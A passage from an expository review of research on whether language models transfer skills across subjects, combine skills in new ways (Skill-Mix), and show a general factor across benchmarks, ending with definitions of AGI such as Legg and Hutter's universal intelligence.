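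Knights-and-knaves puzzles are unlikely to teach a model nearly as much algebra as algebra problems do. Both teams suspect that the model had already learned mathematics in pretraining and needed only some practice at working through problems to use it, and that it had seen far fewer logic puzzles. Neither team measured how much of each subject was in the pretraining text, so this remains a hypothesis.

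The science results also depend heavily on the starting point. Training on mathematics raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 10.7% to 19.6% on GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test on which guessing would score 25%. The model failed to give a usable answer to many questions both before and after training, so the improvement is weak evidence about its knowledge of science.

The order of training also mattered. When the model trained on mathematics and then science, it scored 83% in mathematics and 41% in science, slightly better than copies trained on one subject alone. In the reverse order, it scored 78% in mathematics and 25% in science. The mathematics training erased nearly half of what the model gained from science, and the earlier science training made it worse at learning mathematics. Yang's team don't know why. Mixing the subjects reduced these losses. A model trained on mathematics,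 science and logic together averaged 72% across the three, while one trained on science, then mathematics, then logic averaged 56%.

### The same training in a different family of models

Most of these experiments used Qwen models. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues repeated Huan's experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base with nearly the same problems. They also ran it on Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that already follows instructions.

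After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen improved on 8 of 14 tests in other areas and Gemma improved on 4. Their scores moved in opposite directions on 8 of the 14. In graduate science, Qwen rose from 42.4% to 47.3% while Gemma fell from 38.1% to 35.9%. In software tool use, Qwen fell from 30.9% to 22.7% while Gemma rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. Some of the other differences are a fraction of a point and could be due to chance.

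One of Qwen's failures shows how mathematics training can worsen performance on other tasks. When prompted for five facts about axolotls, the base model correctly made a single request to a fact-finding tool. After training, the model made the same request, then generated further, made-up conversation with the tool and repeated the request, so the marking program counted the answer as wrong.

As in Huan's study, a large part of the apparent benefit comes from CoQA. Qwen's average over the 14 tests rose from 38.2% to 41.6%, but without CoQA it rose only from 40.2% to 40.7%. Gemma's average without CoQA fell by about a point. Huan's team had found small gains in following instructions and spotting false statements, but Qwen's scores on each fell by more than six points in the new run, even though both studies used the same base model. The new run was longer, at 200 steps instead of 140, and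 the two teams' test set-ups clearly differed, since one measured the untrained model at 54.3% on the planning test and the other at 10.7%.

Gemma is a demanding but not quite fair test of the 2025 finding. Its MATH500 score rose only two points, from 80.9% to 82.9%, so it had little new mathematical skill to transfer. Gemma also belongs to a different model family from Qwen and, unlike Qwen, had already learned to follow instructions, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

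The evidence for the comparison between training methods is much stronger. After supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, Gemma got worse on all 14 tests and Qwen on 10, and their averages fell to about 21% and 22%. Reinforcement learning is therefore much less likely to damage other abilities, at least with training recipes like these. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that reinforcement learning makes a model better at other things in general.

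### When the training favours the wrong strategy

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain the mixed results by treating an answer as two steps, in which the model picks a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes the strategies that worked in training more common and the others rarer. In an idealised version of their theory, the model ends up using only the favoured strategies, in the same proportions as before:

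chance of a suitable strategy = (earlier chance of strategies both favoured and suitable) / (earlier chance of all favoured strategies)

Suppose a model responds to a certain kind of question by calculating 50% of the time, listing cases 30% of the time and answering directly 20% of the time. If mathematics training eliminates direct answers and keeps the other two methods in the same proportion, the model will list cases 37.5% of the time (0.3 / 0.8). It will then do better in a subject where such questions require listing cases, and worse in one where they require direct answers. Different starting habits would change these effects.

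According to this theory, supervised fine-tuning is riskier because it favours only the strategies the teacher happened to demonstrate. Qwen's teacher came from the same model family, so its solutions probably resembled Qwen's own more than Gemma's, which may be why Gemma lost more. Real models don't divide their work so neatly, and the theory makes strong mathematical assumptions about how problems resemble each other, but it fits the pattern of gains and losses better than the idea of a single reasoning skill that either improves or doesn't.

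### Learning mathematics from questions about science

A model can also pick up mathematical skill without training on any mathematics problems, if it has a suitable teacher. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, studied a method called on-policy distillation. The student model writes its own answer, and a teacher model then assigns a probability to each token the student wrote. The signal for a token is

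A = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the teacher assigns a token a probability of 0.6 and the student assigned it 0.3, the signal is about +0.7 and the student becomes more likely to write it. If the teacher assigns it 0.1, the signal is about −1.1.

When students trained this way on questions about science or programming, their mathematics scores approached the teacher's. Their programming scores did the same when they trained on mathematics questions. Both kinds of transfer worked well mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model. A stronger teacher from a different base model often improved the student less than a weaker teacher that shared the student's base model.

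This result suggests that training on mathematics changes how a model writes about everything, and that another model can learn the change from any subject. It isn't evidence that science teaches mathematics, because the teacher had learned its mathematics from mathematics problems and the student only copied it through the science questions. Li and Kong's team think the student picks up ways of reasoning rather than answers. In a related experiment, mathematics problems that the teacher had failed in all four attempts were as useful for training as problems it always solved.

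The student also copies the teacher's weaknesses. One teacher was good at mathematics but worse at science than the student, and training with it lowered the student's science score even when every question was about mathematics. This causes trouble for developers who assign a different specialist teacher to each subject. In one test, the mathematics teacher came from a different base model than the student. The teacher for science and instructions came from the same base model as the student and was also very good at mathematics. Giving the mathematics teacher a larger share of the questions made the student worse at mathematics.

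### New ability or old?

If training on almost anything improves a model's mathematics, much of the improvement may come from abilities it acquired in pretraining and seldom used. Researchers test this by giving the untrained model many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in N tries is

Pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will almost always fail on its first attempt, but it has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. If the model could already solve a problem within 1,024 attempts before training, the training may only have made a rare success more common.

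On AIME 2024, mathematics training more than doubled Qwen's success rate on a single attempt, from 15.7% to 33.5%. But with 1,024 attempts, the model solved 90% of the problems before the training and 83% after it. In this case, the training made the model more reliable but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve. Cheng and Huang's team also used a language model to classify the methods in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7.

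About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question, though more attempts might have produced some of those methods. On BoxNet, a task outside mathematics at which the untrained model rarely succeeded, mathematics training raised the success rate with 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Even here, training may only have made an extremely rare ability less rare. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found a similar improvement on zebra puzzles after training on all six of their subjects, which included such puzzles, and they consider it a sign of new skill. They also found that the results depend on how much randomness the model uses when it writes, so the number of attempts a model needs is only a rough measure of its ability.

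On this evidence, most of the transfer from mathematics in these models looks like activation. Transfer is strongest where the model probably knew the subject already and needed only to work through a problem and state an answer. It is weak for unfamiliar kinds of puzzle and for subjects such as law that depend on knowledge mathematics problems don't supply. It is negative when the model's new habits don't suit the task, as when it reasons at length over an email, or when later training overwrites part of what the model learned before.

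All these models are far smaller than the leading ones, and developers such as OpenAI don't publish comparable before-and-after tests. For GPT-4, OpenAI reported only that fine-tuning as a whole left its average exam score about the same. These experiments are too small to show whether long reinforcement learning on many subjects at once gives today's largest models abilities that pretraining did not.

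## Can a model combine skills from different fields in ways it has not seen?

A person can know two subjects and still be unable to use both at once. A lawyer who writes good sonnets might fail to write a valid contract as a sonnet, because every word would have to suit both the law and the rhyme. The same could be true of a language model, so the ability to combine skills has to be tested separately. Microsoft's researchers looked for this ability with combinations such as the rhyming proof. But they chose the combinations themselves, and other people may have had the same ideas and posted the results online, so the model may have seen similar examples in training.

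### Drawing skills at random

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, left the choice to chance. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herrings and spatial reasoning, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and beekeeping. Their program draws k skills and one topic at random, and the model has to write a short text on the topic that uses all the skills. Every skill has a Wikipedia entry or listing, so a model has almost certainly read about each one separately. With a round 100 skills, the number of possible five-skill tasks is

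C(100, 5) × 100 = 75,287,520 × 100 ≈ 7.5 billion

where C(100, 5) is the number of ways to choose five skills from 100. With two skills there are only 495,000 tasks. The team published just a tenth of its skills and topics, to make it harder for developers to train for the test.

One task was to write up to three sentences about duelling that showed metaphor, everyday physics, self-serving bias (taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure) and a statistical syllogism (arguing from what is true of most cases to a particular one). GPT-4 wrote as a boastful duellist who calls the fight a "dance with steel" and says his victory is as certain as a falling object's path to the ground. He says he is nimble, "just like most others of my reputation", and ends: "Defeat? Only possible due to an uneven battlefield, not my inadequacy." This first attempt was one sentence too long,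 but GPT-4 fixed it when asked to check. The researchers tried some four-skill tasks themselves and took over seven minutes each on average.

### How the models of 2023 did

GPT-4 also did most of the marking. A text could earn one point for each skill, plus one each for staying on topic, making sense and having at most k − 1 sentences. The team used 100 combinations for each value of k. Each model wrote three texts per combination, GPT-4 marked each text three times, and only the best text counted. The table shows the percentage of combinations for which each model earned full marks.

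| Model and marking | 2 skills | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4, no credit for a skill it names | 91 | 63 | 45 | 24 | 19 |
| GPT-4, also leaving out common skills | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5, no credit for a skill it names | 43 | 10 | 1 | 0 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 28 | 2 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

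The second and fifth rows deal with answers that earn points by naming a skill without using it. For example, when asked for a statistical syllogism in a story about a duel, GPT-3.5 wrote that "the statistical syllogism prevailed". When the team stopped giving credit for such answers, GPT-3.5 lost nearly all its successes on tasks combining four skills, while GPT-4 kept most of its successes.

These results also suggest that the ability to combine skills is partly separate from performance in each subject. Qwen-14B-Chat beat Llama 2 70B on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, but it scored 16% on two-skill tasks, while Llama scored 28%. Yu and colleagues suspected that some developers had trained their models too narrowly for popular benchmarks.

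GPT-4 marked its own work. Sanjeev Arora of Princeton University, who led the project, argued in Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* (2024) that this was fair because the model has no memory of having written the text. But a model that misunderstands a skill when writing will probably misunderstand it when marking too. The team's other grader, Llama 2 70B, gave higher marks to models from its own family, but it still gave GPT-4 full marks on 63% of five-skill tasks, compared with 27% for the next best model. GPT-4's lead therefore doesn't come from bias in its own marking.

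The absolute scores are less certain. Five researchers marked five of GPT-4's texts by hand, and GPT-4's own marks differed from their average about as much as the researchers' marks differed from each other. But the researchers were stricter about whether a text made sense, while the machine graders gave that point over 90% of the time. Counting only the best of three texts also inflates every model's score, so GPT-4's 24% with five skills means that between 8% and 24% of its individual texts earned full marks.

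### Were the combinations new?

The 7.5 billion possible tasks don't by themselves show that GPT-4 wrote anything new, since a large training set contains tens of billions of sentences. It also matters how rare the skills and topics are. The team estimated this from samples of RedPajama, a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, because OpenAI had not released GPT-4's training data. After removing 17 common skills, they put the average frequency of a skill at no more than 1.44% of short passages and that of a topic at no more than 0.22%. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages containing a given five-skill combination is at most

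0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion sentences ≈ 0.07

At most about 7% of the combinations would then appear in the collection, and GPT-4 succeeded on 12%. Even if it succeeded on every combination that had appeared, more than a third of its successes would be on new combinations. With six skills, the expected number falls to 0.001 and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%, so nearly all of those successes would be on new combinations.

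Yu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had gone beyond the behaviour of a "stochastic parrot", which they defined narrowly as a system that can't use combinations of skills absent from its training text. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that he found the demonstration convincing. The phrase comes from a 2021 paper, co-written by Emily Bender, about systems that put text together "without any reference to meaning". Producing a new combination doesn't settle whether a system does that.

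Even on the narrow definition, the calculation for five skills depends heavily on the size of GPT-4's training set. With 2 trillion tokens instead of 1.2 trillion, the share of combinations expected to appear in the training set rises from 7% to 11%, barely below GPT-4's score. In a talk, *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, Arora assumed about 10 trillion tokens, which would raise the share to 57% and invalidate the argument for five skills. The argument for six would still hold, since only 0.8% of those combinations would be expected to appear.

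But the six-skill result rests on very few texts. The team seems to have calculated the third row from only those of its original 100 combinations that contained no common skill. That would leave about 32 six-skill combinations, so 8% would be two or three successes. The assumption that skills occur independently is also doubtful, and the team checked it only for pairs. A writer who uses one rhetorical device probably uses others, so some combinations will be much more common than the formula predicts.

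GPT-4 still probably produced some combinations it had never seen, since few people have used a statistical syllogism when writing about duelling. But the evidence doesn't justify Quanta Magazine's description of the six-skill texts as "statistically impossible" to find in the training data.

### Why larger models might combine more skills

Arora had expected something like this result from a theory he developed with Anirudh Goyal of Google DeepMind. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), they imagine a list of skills and a huge collection of short texts, each linked to the skills a reader needs to understand it. For example, to know who "they" are in the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," a reader must interpret a pronoun, understand "because" and know something about councils and demonstrations.

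The theory assumes that each text requires a random set of skills, and that multiple-choice questions, such as "Who feared violence?", can test whether a model has understood the text. It also assumes that mistakes on these questions closely follow the model's avoidable prediction error, the part not caused by the unpredictability of language itself. In published measurements, this error falls by about half when developers make both the model and its training set ten times larger.

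Suppose a model misunderstands 10% of texts. Because the texts mix skills at random, the mistakes can't all fall on texts that need one skill and spare the rest, and Arora and Goyal prove a limit on how many skills can have a high failure rate. Now make the model and its data ten times larger, so that it misunderstands only 5%, and join the texts in pairs. The share of pairs with a mistake in either half is at most

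2 × 5% = 10%

which is the same as the original share for single texts. The limit that applied to single skills therefore applies to pairs of skills. Another tenfold increase extends it to groups of four, and another to groups of eight. With 10,000 skills there are about 10³² ways to pick eight in order, so no training set could contain more than a tiny fraction of them.

The theory's assumptions are a poor fit for combinations of distant fields, although Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that they were "not crazy by any means". Real texts don't mix skills at random. Contracts, for example, are rarely written in verse, and Arora and Goyal guarantee competence only on the kinds of text found in the data. Their proof also counts two skills as used together if one is needed for the first of two joined texts and the other for the second, which is closer to answering two questions in a row than to writing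 a contract in verse. The theory is also about understanding texts, while Skill-Mix tests whether a model can write them.

### Learning to combine from simpler examples

Small models did badly on Skill-Mix, but they can learn to do better. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write texts with one, two or three skills, then fine-tuned two small models on the 13,957 texts that earned full marks. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The researchers tested the models on combinations of other skills, such as logic and everyday physics, which the models had seen only one at a time.

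| Model | 3 skills, before | 3 skills, after | 4 skills, before | 4 skills, after | 5 skills, before | 5 skills, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 4% | 37% | 1% | 9% | 0% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 49% | 1% | 26% | 1% | 13% |

To check whether the models had just learned the individual skills better, the team trained another copy of Llama on the single-skill texts alone. Its success rate rose from 46% to 87% with one skill, but only from 4% to 5% with three. Practice at combining skills therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and its benefits carried over from literary skills to logical ones and from three skills to four or five. This is positive transfer, although Zhao and Kaur's team acknowledged that these were all language skills and fairly closely related.

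GPT-4 had written the training texts and marked the tests, so the models might have scored higher by imitating its style. But when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus marked tests on combinations from the full list of skills, Llama's score with three skills still rose from 7% to 57%. The team did not repeat the training with different random seeds because of the high cost, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

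*Skill Neologisms* (2026) used Skill-Mix to test another way of teaching skills to a small Llama model. The researchers trained a new token for each of two skills, which works like an invented word that the model can take as an instruction. When they put both tokens in a prompt, the model used both skills with high accuracy, although the training had never combined them. However, the training had combined each skill with others, so only this particular pair was new.

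### Reasoning with several skills

A model can pass Skill-Mix without using the result of one skill in another. The duellist mentions that objects fall, but his argument doesn't depend on the physics. The limit of k − 1 sentences forces at least two skills to share a sentence, but the others can appear in separate sentences. Working out what a supplier owes under a contract is different, because the arithmetic depends on reading the clauses correctly.

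Small models often fail to combine skills they have practised only separately. *OMEGA* (2025) describes models trained by reinforcement learning on pairs of mathematical skills, one skill at a time. The models often solved more than 69% of problems that needed one skill, but almost always failed to generalise to problems that needed both. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion weights scored 100% on each of its separately trained skills, but its median score on pairs of them was 0%.

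Models combine skills much better after training on some combined problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion weights solved 40% of three-part problems after ordinary reinforcement learning and 69% after training that included two-part problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 58% and 78%. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to longer ones, but only if the model had first seen worked two-part examples. Without them it made no progress, even though it had all the separate skills. This conflicts with an earlier study in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it already had, so the examples may not always be necessary. GPT-4 probably saw many examples of combined skills in training, since ordinary prose often uses several in a paragraph, although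 such prose rarely includes arithmetic in base 9.

No one seems to have published Skill-Mix scores for the leading models of 2026, but Arora and others have built a harder test with answers that are easier to check. The test, described in *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026), combines 558 skills from nine areas, including mathematics, science, programming, planning and creative writing. Each task has two to ten steps, and each step after the first depends on the previous answer and belongs to a different area from the step before. For example, a model might do a calculation and then use the result to plan a schedule. The team also gave the models questions that needed only one skill, to measure how much combining skills lowered their scores.

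GPT-5.5 averaged 72.8% on the single-skill questions and 68.2% on the mixed tasks across five areas with checkable answers. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 75.0% to 70.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81.7% to 76.3%. Smaller models lost more, with GPT-5.4 mini falling from 29.9% to 19.9%. More than half of GPT-5.5's loss came from planning, where its score dropped from 58.2% to 44.5%, while its programming score barely changed.

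The most common failure was continuing to use the previous step's skill. After a geometry calculation, for example, one model gave another short number when the next step asked for a passage of creative writing. Some of the loss may instead come from wrong answers early in a chain, which can spoil the steps that depend on them. The leading models therefore keep most of their ability when they switch between fields, at least one step at a time. He and colleagues didn't ask the models to use several fields within one sentence, as Skill-Mix does. They published their results shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

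## Does one general factor lie behind scores in many subjects?

Language models that do well in one subject usually do well in others. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 at law, programming and most kinds of mathematics, and the strongest models of 2026 beat GPT-4 at all of them. Psychologists have known of a similar pattern in people for over a century, and many attribute it to a general intelligence that helps with every kind of mental task. If models' scores follow the same pattern, that could be a sign that models have a general intelligence too.

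### Spearman's pupils

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the psychologist Charles Spearman compared how well schoolchildren did at different things. He measured the agreement between two sets of marks by their correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. If x and y are the distances of a pupil's two marks from the class averages, then

r = (sum of x × y) / √(sum of x² × sum of y²)

At one preparatory school, performance in Classics, French, English and mathematics correlated at 0.71 on average. Pupils who could tell apart two nearly identical musical notes also tended to do better in these subjects, with an average correlation of 0.57.

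Spearman concluded that dissimilar abilities correlate because they all depend, to different degrees, on some "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets matter because the marks alone don't show whether there is one such function or several. He compared this to two people whose wealth rises and falls together because they own some of the same shares. He called identifying the common element "a later and very different task".

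### From a table of scores to a factor

To look for a general factor in language models, researchers treat the models as the pupils. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.)

A common next step is principal component analysis. A program gives each benchmark a multiplier, multiplies each model's scores by these, and adds up the results. It chooses the multipliers that make the totals vary most between models. The squares of the multipliers must add up to 1, or the program could increase the variation just by using bigger multipliers. The resulting total is called the first component, and its variance across models is called its eigenvalue.

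Suppose there are five benchmarks and every pair correlates at 0.875. The best multipliers are then all equal. Each benchmark contributes 1 for its own variance and 0.875 for each of the four others, so

eigenvalue = 1 + 4 × 0.875 = 4.5

The five rescaled benchmarks have a total variance of 5, so the first component explains 4.5 / 5 = 90% of it. One number per model could reconstruct most of the table. If the benchmarks were unrelated, each of the five components would explain only 20%.

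Factor analysis is a related method meant to model only what the tests share, leaving out whatever is peculiar to each. The two methods can give quite different percentages for the same scores.

### Ability or achievement?

In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac collected test results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, for *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). Many were near-copies, which could have inflated the correlations, so Ilić and Gignac kept only 591. They used 12 tests, including GSM8K, various parts of MMLU and two tests of common sense and reading.

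The models' scores correlated positively for all 66 pairs of tests, with an average correlation of 0.73. People's scores on varied mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance in the models' scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

The exact percentage depends on some choices that Ilić and Gignac made after seeing the data. They had expected four groups of abilities beneath the general factor, but that model gave impossible results, so they settled on a general factor plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading. The tests share a strong common dimension regardless of this choice, because with 12 tests and an average correlation of 0.73, the first principal component must explain at least (1 + 11 × 0.73) / 12, or about 75%, of the variance.

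Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it was intelligence or only achievement, meaning expertise acquired through training. A test of intelligence should present new problems. They thought achievement was the better-supported description because of how developers build and train models. They pointed out that models often fail to generalise what they have learned and make mistakes that people of modest ability avoid. GPT-6 Astra's success with unfamiliar games weakens this argument for current models, but not for the 591 models in the sample.

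Their other reason was that the tests were too narrow. None measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and two of the three reasoning tests were about mathematics. Scores on similar tests correlate more strongly, so a more varied set might have produced a weaker factor.

### GPT-4 at 58 out of 100

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracks the general factor over time, using scores on 14 benchmarks from 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. More than half of the scores are missing because developers stop reporting old benchmarks and nobody tests old models on new ones. The main analysis therefore covers the 19 models with scores on all of MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, MATH and GPQA Diamond. The first component had an eigenvalue of 4.50 and explained 90% of the variance, the same as in the example above.

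Krakauer then placed the 19 models on a scale from 0 for the weakest, Llama 2 70B Chat, to 100 for the strongest, o1-preview. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 14, GPT-4 scored 58 and GPT-4o scored 86. GPT-4's score means that it was a little over halfway from the weakest model to the strongest, not that it had 58% of a general intelligence. Adding a stronger model would lower GPT-4's score.

To see whether the factor changed, Krakauer divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately. This analysis left out GPQA Diamond.

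| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance explained by first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He attributes the fall to developers starting to specialise. In 2023 they mostly used the same method, training bigger models on more data, so their models improved at everything together. Later, some trained models to reason at length or use tools, which helped more with some tests than with others.

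That is plausible, but the last row depends on only four models. If four models had random, unrelated scores on four tests, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average, because such a small group can differ in only a few independent ways. The 64% figure is therefore almost no evidence of how strong the factor was by then. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. The best models were also approaching full marks on some of these tests, which leaves only small differences between them and can weaken correlations even without specialisation. When Krakauer pooled the models from all periods, the first component always explained more than 90% of the variance.

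After removing the first component from the five-test scores, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative and that all ten averaged −0.24. He took this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But the calculation itself produces negative correlations. When the tests count about equally, removing the component leaves roughly the difference between each score and the model's own average. These differences must add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on others. In the example with five equally correlated tests, every remaining correlation would be exactly −0.25, even with no trade-off between skills.

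The exceptions were MATH and GPQA Diamond, which still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval, at 0.53. Some models may be relatively better at hard reasoning and others at routine procedures, though 19 models are too few to be sure.

### Larger samples from 2026

The general factor also appears in newer models. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a public leaderboard from July 2026 with 12 benchmarks and 421 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. For the 96 configurations with all 12 scores, the first component explained 79.4% of the variance. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or long tasks with tools, but they didn't form a separate factor under the rule Zhu set in advance.

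*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. The scores came from the same leaderboard, so this isn't independent confirmation. These benchmarks include few creative tasks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tests creativity in six areas, including storytelling, and reports one factor that explains 81.5% of the variance across 83 models.

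Researchers can also find many factors with other tests and rules. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including ones they named "long-document comprehension" and "social and ethical judgment". They used a more lenient rule for deciding how many factors to keep. Their method also assumed that the eight skills were uncorrelated, so it couldn't reveal a general ability behind them all.

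Models also show some specialisation beyond the general factor. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained about half of the variance. Models that scored high on a smaller second component were good at computer-based tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness". Zhu found that a model's average on the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variance in its scores on a work benchmark. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%, but the advantage disappeared with some other prediction methods.

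### How much is just size and age?

Unlike human test-takers, language models are released in successive versions, each meant to improve on the last. A newer model usually has more computing power and better data behind it, so almost any test would rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one. These improvements alone would produce positive correlations between any two subjects that benefit from them. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warned that the figure tends to be higher for benchmarks that cover many years of models.

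Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the average correlation between scores on 19 reasoning tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when he adjusted for model size, measured by number of weights. He suspects that Ilić and Gignac's factor is largely a stand-in for size. In their data, however, the number of weights correlated with the factor at 0.54, so it accounts for only about 29% (0.54²) of the differences between models on the factor. The number of weights is an incomplete measure of scale because it leaves out the amount of training text.

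Kearns also proposed a statistical model that takes size into account. It produced two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, in place of one dominant factor with 72%. But he had also rescaled the scores, and an analysis of the rescaled scores without any information about size gave almost the same split. The split therefore seems to come from the rescaling.

Other researchers have adjusted for release date. In Krakauer's five-test analysis, this reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. Zhu used factor analysis and found that the main factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was large, and the true change could be anything from a small rise to a fall of more than 30 points. A general factor remains after these adjustments, though it is probably weaker. Models released in the same month can still differ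 greatly in size and budget, so adjusting for release date doesn't remove every common cause.

### A perfect factor without any transfer

Take again the system with separate networks for law and chemistry, where neither subject can help the other. Suppose that each year its developer enlarges both networks and gives each more text on its own subject. Three successive versions score 40, 60 and 80 in law and 30, 40 and 50 in chemistry. The distances from the averages are −20, 0 and 20 for law and −10, 0 and 10 for chemistry, so the correlation is

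r = (200 + 0 + 200) / √(800 × 200) = 1

The first component explains 100% of the variance, but only because the developer spent money on both networks.

Transfer can also occur without affecting the results of a factor analysis. If training on code raised every model's law score by three points, the correlations would stay the same, because adding a constant doesn't change how models differ from each other. Establishing transfer within a model therefore takes a training experiment, not just correlations across models.

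Real models use the same weights for many subjects, so some of their general factor may well come from transfer. But Krakauer lists other likely causes. Developers train on overlapping web text, and they optimise their models for the same well-known benchmarks. A model whose developer works hard on all these benchmarks will do well on all of them, even if the skills they test have nothing in common.

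Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability underlies performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, models have many separate abilities, and developers pay to improve each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be to check whether scores on an unusual skill that no developer had trained for also correlated with the general factor. Such a benchmark is hard to design without knowing what is in the training data.

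Psychologists have had the same argument about people. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor could arise without any general ability, if each test draws on many small mental processes and different tests share some of them. Others have suggested that abilities strengthen each other as a child develops. In these theories the general factor is a useful summary of the scores but does not cause them.

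A general factor also doesn't measure how capable models are. Ilić and Gignac found a very strong one in a group of models that, on average, solved only 18% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. A general factor describes how models in a group differ, so no one could calculate it from GPT-4's scores alone. Microsoft's researchers made a claim about what one model could do, and judging it requires a standard for how much a general intelligence must be able to do.

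## By which definitions does GPT-4 count as generally intelligent?

Researchers have proposed many definitions of general intelligence, and GPT-4 meets some and fails others. Some definitions can't settle whether GPT-4 qualifies, because they rank systems on a scale with no minimum score for general intelligence. The choice of definition has also had consequences outside research, since Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once depended on whether OpenAI had built an AGI.

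### Where the term came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud about military technology. He meant systems that match or beat the human brain "in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" (quoted in Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, *Position*, 2023). GPT-4 falls far short of this definition because it couldn't learn a job over several weeks or carry out a long plan.

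Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, report that Shane Legg, a member of their team at Google DeepMind, thought of the same phrase in 2001 without knowing about Gubrud's article, and suggested it to Ben Goertzel as a book title. According to the book, an AGI has some self-understanding and self-control, solves complex problems in varied settings, and can learn to solve problems it didn't know about when it was created. By this definition, GPT-4 is a partial AGI at best. It solved complex problems in many subjects and could pick up an unfamiliar task from examples in a prompt, but it lost what it had learned when the conversation ended.

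Legg and Goertzel also popularised a shorter definition of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues point out that this does not specify which tasks or which people.

### Success across all possible environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to replace such vague wording with mathematics. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. The best policy is always to guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a player who notices can do better.

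The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one 1/1,048,576. An agent that gets half the possible reward in the simpler environment adds 512 times as much to its score as an agent that gets all of it in the more complex one.

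Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low on this measure because it could do nothing except play one fairly complex game, though it played that game superbly. Legg and Hutter calculate that a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would outscore it, because almost every environment has some regularity that such a program can exploit.

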